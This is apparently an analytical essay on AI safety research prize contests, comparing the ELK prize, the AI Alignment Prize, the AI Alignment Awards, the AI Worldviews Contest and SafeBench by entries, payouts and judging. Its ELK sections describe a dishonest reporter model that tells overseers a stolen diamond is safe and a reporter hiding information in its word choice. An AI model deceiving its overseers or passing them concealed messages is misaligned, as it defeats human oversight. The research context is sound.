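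Two kinds of reporter would give the same answers in training. An honest reporter translates what the system knows, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest reporter.

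In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered awards of $5,000 to $50,000. ARC had already listed several counterexamples, each describing a possible AI system that would defeat a training method. A proposal earned a prize if it survived all of them, so that ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat it. A counterexample had to be possible but did not have to be likely.

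Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers varied with the guard system's internal state. The camera shows the same picture whether the diamond is there or a thief has faked it. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases because it answers as a person watching the camera would, while an honest reporter gives different answers. But a dishonest reporter could use the internal state to choose at random among the situations a person would find plausible, so its answers would vary but still be unreliable. ARC had listed this counterexample in advance, so the best proposals of this kind received only an honourable mention, worth $1,000.

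Others proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers helped a second AI system with some task. ARC replied that the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. This idea also earned $1,000. Some entrants prevented this by restricting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC could defeat these versions only by assuming that a reporter could hide information in facts people could not check, such as events on the far side of the Moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it awarded prizes.

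The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran an unusual kind of threshold prize, because entrants could win with a method that ARC expected to fail. According to its summary of the results, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prizes averaged about $7,800. ARC found a counterexample to each of the main strategies, although it was unsure whether some of the systems it imagined could exist. The contest clarified why the problem is hard, and entrants had little to gain from overclaiming because ARC looked for the flaws itself, whatever they claimed.

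### What the ELK entries had in common

ARC grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that defeated them. This measures duplication better than similar wording would, because two proposals that look different but fail for the same reason give the funder only one chance of success. The summary has 16 headings and covers about 90% of the submissions, or about 11 proposals per heading. Some proposals combined several strategies, so the groups overlap.

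Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered, though several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. ARC admitted that it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". The convergence probably came partly from the contest's own materials, since entrants had all read the same long report on ARC's way of thinking and the strategies it had tried. But few newcomers could have taken part without that report.

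The payment rule did not encourage entrants to spread across different approaches. In the earlier example of two approaches, when entrants compete for one prize, crowding on A eventually leads some of them to choose B. A threshold prize pays everyone who succeeds, so an entrant has a 30% chance with A and a 15% chance with B however many others choose A. Nobody has a reason to switch to B. Threshold prizes remove the rivalry that makes people rush, but that rivalry also leads some of them to try less popular ideas.

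The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had a partial remedy, which was to require later proposals to deal with each new counterexample it published. This closed off approaches that earlier entrants had exhausted. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first 30 proposals earned $70,000, about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that money, the other 167 earned about $1,200 each. The rising standard may explain the drop, but so might repetition or a difference in who entered early. ARC also said that its standards were slightly inconsistent between the two halves of the contest and that it did not plan to correct its mistakes.

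The first round had a simple protection against favouritism. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have won $15,000, but he could not receive a prize because he sat on ARC's board.

After the contest, a commenter asked whether the Alignment Research Center (ARC) thought the problem could be solved. Mark Xu, who worked on the problem at ARC, put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three. ARC then moved towards more mathematical research. It describes a paper on formalising "the presumption of independence" as central to its approach to ELK at the time. The estimation contest and the disproved conjecture of 2026 are part of ARC's later work. Jacob Hilton, who won prizes in the first round of the ELK contest, is the first author of the 2026 paper on that conjecture. One case isn't enough to show that the contest launched anyone's career, but a funder should count the people a contest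 finds as well as the proposals it receives.

### Four rounds with fewer and fewer entries

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017 with a planned $5,000 for the best writing on alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report in *Announcement* that they paid $15,000 instead because the first round drew so much good work. Figures from the forum LessWrong show that entries then fell.

| Round | Entries | Total paid | Paid per entry |
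|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The last round gave entrants the most time and paid out the most money, yet it attracted fewer than two entries a month, down from about 20 at the start. Under ordinary models of entry, the number should recover somewhat, since each remaining entrant has a better chance of winning. A commenter made this argument when Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize in *Announcement*, and suggested running it for longer to see where the number of entries settled.

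The organisers thought that the early rounds had benefited from novelty and that the prize offered too little money and prestige. Some readers said instead that they had looked at the winning entries and decided they could not compete with people who already worked on alignment, often with other funding. One had felt this way as early as the second round. Hofstetter and colleagues found something similar when people who had won nothing in one contest stayed away from the next. Here, even people who had never entered seem to have been discouraged.

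The evidence is mixed on whether the prize paid for work that would have happened anyway. Vanessa Kosoy, who won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out a mathematical research programme, wrote that without the prize she would probably not have written it, or would have written it much later. Another winner had developed an idea in spare time while studying and doing unrelated research. But one reader considered writing more for the prize and did nothing extra. This evidence comes from a few volunteered comments, and people who had lost all interest in the prize were the least likely to leave one.

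Readers suggested accepting nominations, promising to keep the prizes going for some time, and deducting from each prize any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work. After hearing from entrants, one organiser concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards more than a competition, perhaps a subsidy for study and mentoring. Harms's 2026 corrigibility prizes reflected part of this advice by requiring no application and favouring less established researchers.

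Judging also took time, and one organiser said he did not enjoy working on a project that wasn't growing. Mowshowitz promised to write up the lessons of the prize within a month, but readers were still reminding him long afterwards, so later organisers had to learn mainly from a comment thread.

### Disputes about who should judge

In 2022, the AI Alignment Awards invited proposals on two open-ended questions. One was how to prevent goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to build systems that let people shut them down. The organisers offered up to $100,000 for an exceptional entry but warned that most prizes would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

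Critics objected to the judging panel within days. One counted only one first-author paper at leading machine learning conferences between the four judges. He expected researchers outside the alignment community to conclude that the community had plenty of money but could not persuade one senior scientist to take part. Someone who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize agreed, and said that prize had reduced the same problem by using partly numerical criteria and a larger, more varied panel.

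The organisers replied that they had chosen judges who had thought hard about these particular questions. One judge was the first author of the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, and another was the first author of a founding paper on corrigibility. The organisers also said that established researchers were not their main audience and that nobody yet understood the problems well enough to write precise criteria.

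This is a fair answer to the complaint about credentials, since specialists notice more flaws, but a weaker one to another reader, who associated two of the judges with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment and wondered how they would treat modest proposals. A famous professor with the same outlook would not have resolved that concern. The organisers could have tested for a shared bias by asking a few researchers with other views to score a sample of the entries.

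The AI Alignment Awards received 118 submissions and gave seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000. The organisers published the judges' comments on the winners. Future entrants can learn more about the standard from these comments than from a list of prize amounts.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran the AI Worldviews Contest to find arguments that might change its mind about when AI might transform society and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The contest received 135 entries and awarded two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000, for a total of $225,000 (Schukraft, 2023).

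The prizes were fairly similar in size, but fewer than one entry in twenty won anything, so a merely competent essay was unlikely to earn a reward. That suits a funder who needs only a few new arguments and can ignore the rest. The format gives less assurance that the winning essays were correct, because nobody could run a held-out test of a claim about the coming decades, and the judges had to assess challenges to views that the funder already held. Schukraft published caveats alongside the list of winners. Open Philanthropy also gave a separate $75,000, more than any entrant received, to the Forecasting Research Institute for a report it had already published. This retroactive prize rewarded a much larger project than an essay written for a deadline.

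### Prizes for tests and for flaws

The Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a contest for benchmarks that measure the risks of AI systems or help to reduce them, from 2024 to 2025. It had $250,000 for prizes, the same as the Inverse Scaling Prize, and gave three first prizes of $50,000 and five smaller awards. If it paid out the full amount, the smaller awards averaged $20,000.

The Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded datasets that reveal something new about models, so its funder gained most from the most striking result. SafeBench rewarded benchmarks for other researchers to use. Giving eight awards was reasonable for that purpose, provided the judges looked for faults in each winner, because a faulty benchmark misleads everyone who uses it. A dataset can pass a check of its labels and still measure the wrong thing, as Modus Tollens shows, where the correct answer is always "Yes".

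Entrants in OpenAI's 2025 red-teaming contest reported flaws in a model with freely downloadable weights. They sent in more than 600 submissions, according to Durner, who took part.

The 2026 contests described earlier rely more on programs than on panels to judge entries. ARC's estimation contest and Stanford's prediction contest both rank entries by their scores on held-out data. This avoids arguments about a panel's outlook, but it works only for questions whose answers an organiser can score numerically. In 2022, organisers could not do this for goal misgeneralisation or shutdown.

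### Comparing the results

| Contest | What entrants submitted | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Largest award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2018 | Writing on alignment | 99 in four rounds | 17 | $60,000 | $7,500 |
| ELK, 2022 | Training methods | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $20,000, of a possible $50,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | Datasets | 99 in two rounds | 11 | $55,000 | $5,000, of a possible $100,000 |
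| AI Alignment Awards, 2022–2023 | Proposals on two problems | 118 | 12 | About $100,000 at most | $16,000, of a possible $100,000 |
| AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Essays | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $50,000 |
| SafeBench, 2024–2025 | Benchmarks | — | 8 | Up to $250,000 | $50,000 |

In three of the six contests, the organisers advertised a top prize that nobody won. Each time they had reserved it for exceptional work, so they broke no promise. But someone deciding whether to spend three months on a similar contest should give the size of the top prize little weight. If enough people reason this way, a large top prize will no longer draw them towards long shots. Organisers can make it more believable that they will award the prize by publishing the standard in advance, as a rubric or a worked example of a winning entry.

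None of these organisers assigned their rules at random, so the table cannot show what any rule caused. The ELK contest attracted almost twenty times as many entries as the last round of the AI Alignment Prize. Its larger awards could account for the gap, but so could its single well-explained problem or its timing, more than three years later, when many more people were interested in alignment. We also cannot compare the quality of the work, because no panel scored entries from different contests on the same scale.

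An organiser could learn more by randomly assigning entrants to two prize schedules, as Graff Zivin and Lyons did in Baja California. One contest would still give only a rough answer. If the 118 entries of the AI Alignment Awards were split into two groups of 59, average quality would have to differ by at least half a standard deviation for the organiser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect smaller differences as reliably, several organisers would need to run the same experiment and combine their results.
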